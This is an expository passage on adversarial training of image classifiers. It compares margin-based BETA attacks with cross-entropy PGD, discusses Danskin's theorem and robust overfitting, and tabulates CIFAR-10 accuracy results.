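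All these results treat the cross-entropy loss as the quantity to maximise. Robey and colleagues objected that users care about wrong answers, and that the perturbation with the highest loss need not cause one. For example, a network might choose among ten classes. At one perturbation it gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, another class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each, so its answer is right and the loss is 2.21. At a second perturbation it gives the correct class 0.49 and one other class 0.51, so its answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An attack with an inner gap of zero picks the first perturbation and misses the error.

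A small robust loss still guarantees few errors, because the loss on a wrong answer is always at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. Their conclusion that the usual objective loses all guarantees of robustness is therefore too strong. Their objection matters when the robust loss stays large, as it does on CIFAR-10, where even good networks fail on many images.

An alternative attack, BETA, maximises each wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If the attack solves these problems exactly, the largest difference is positive when some allowed perturbation causes an error and negative when none does. With 30 steps and one start, BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine strong CIFAR-10 networks, although AutoAttack ran for more steps and used restarts.

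Robey and colleagues choose the perturbation that minimises the margin, but update the weights to reduce cross-entropy. With two classes, this perturbation also maximises cross-entropy, because the loss rises whenever the margin falls. With more classes it no longer does, so Danskin's theorem does not apply. The true gradient then includes a term for how the perturbation changes with the weights, and the training step omits this term even when the perturbation is computed exactly.

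In ordinary PGD training of an 18-layer network, robust accuracy on test images peaked and then declined, a pattern known as robust overfitting. Under a 40-step attack, it fell from a best of 45.9% to 39.5% at the end of training. When the network was trained with ten-step BETA, a margin attack, it fell only from 45.2% to 45.0%. The margin attack therefore prevented the decline in this setting, but this doesn't show that cross-entropy attacks cause robust overfitting in general.

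Robey and colleagues also varied the number of inner steps. The table gives results for the best saved version of each network, tested with APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Training attack | Attack gradients per example | Clean images | Under APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 82.0% | 41.6% |
| Ten-step PGD | 10 | 83.7% | 44.4% |
| Five-step BETA | 45 | 87.0% | 41.4% |
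| Ten-step BETA | 90 | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| Twenty-step BETA | 180 | 82.1% | 45.3% |

More inner steps made the BETA-trained networks more robust and less accurate on clean images. The first doubling of the number of steps added three points of robustness, and the second added one. Twenty-step BETA used 18 times as many attack gradients as ten-step PGD and gained 0.9 points. At its best, the FGSM-trained network came within three points of the PGD-trained one, but by the end of training its accuracy under the same test attack was 0.0%.
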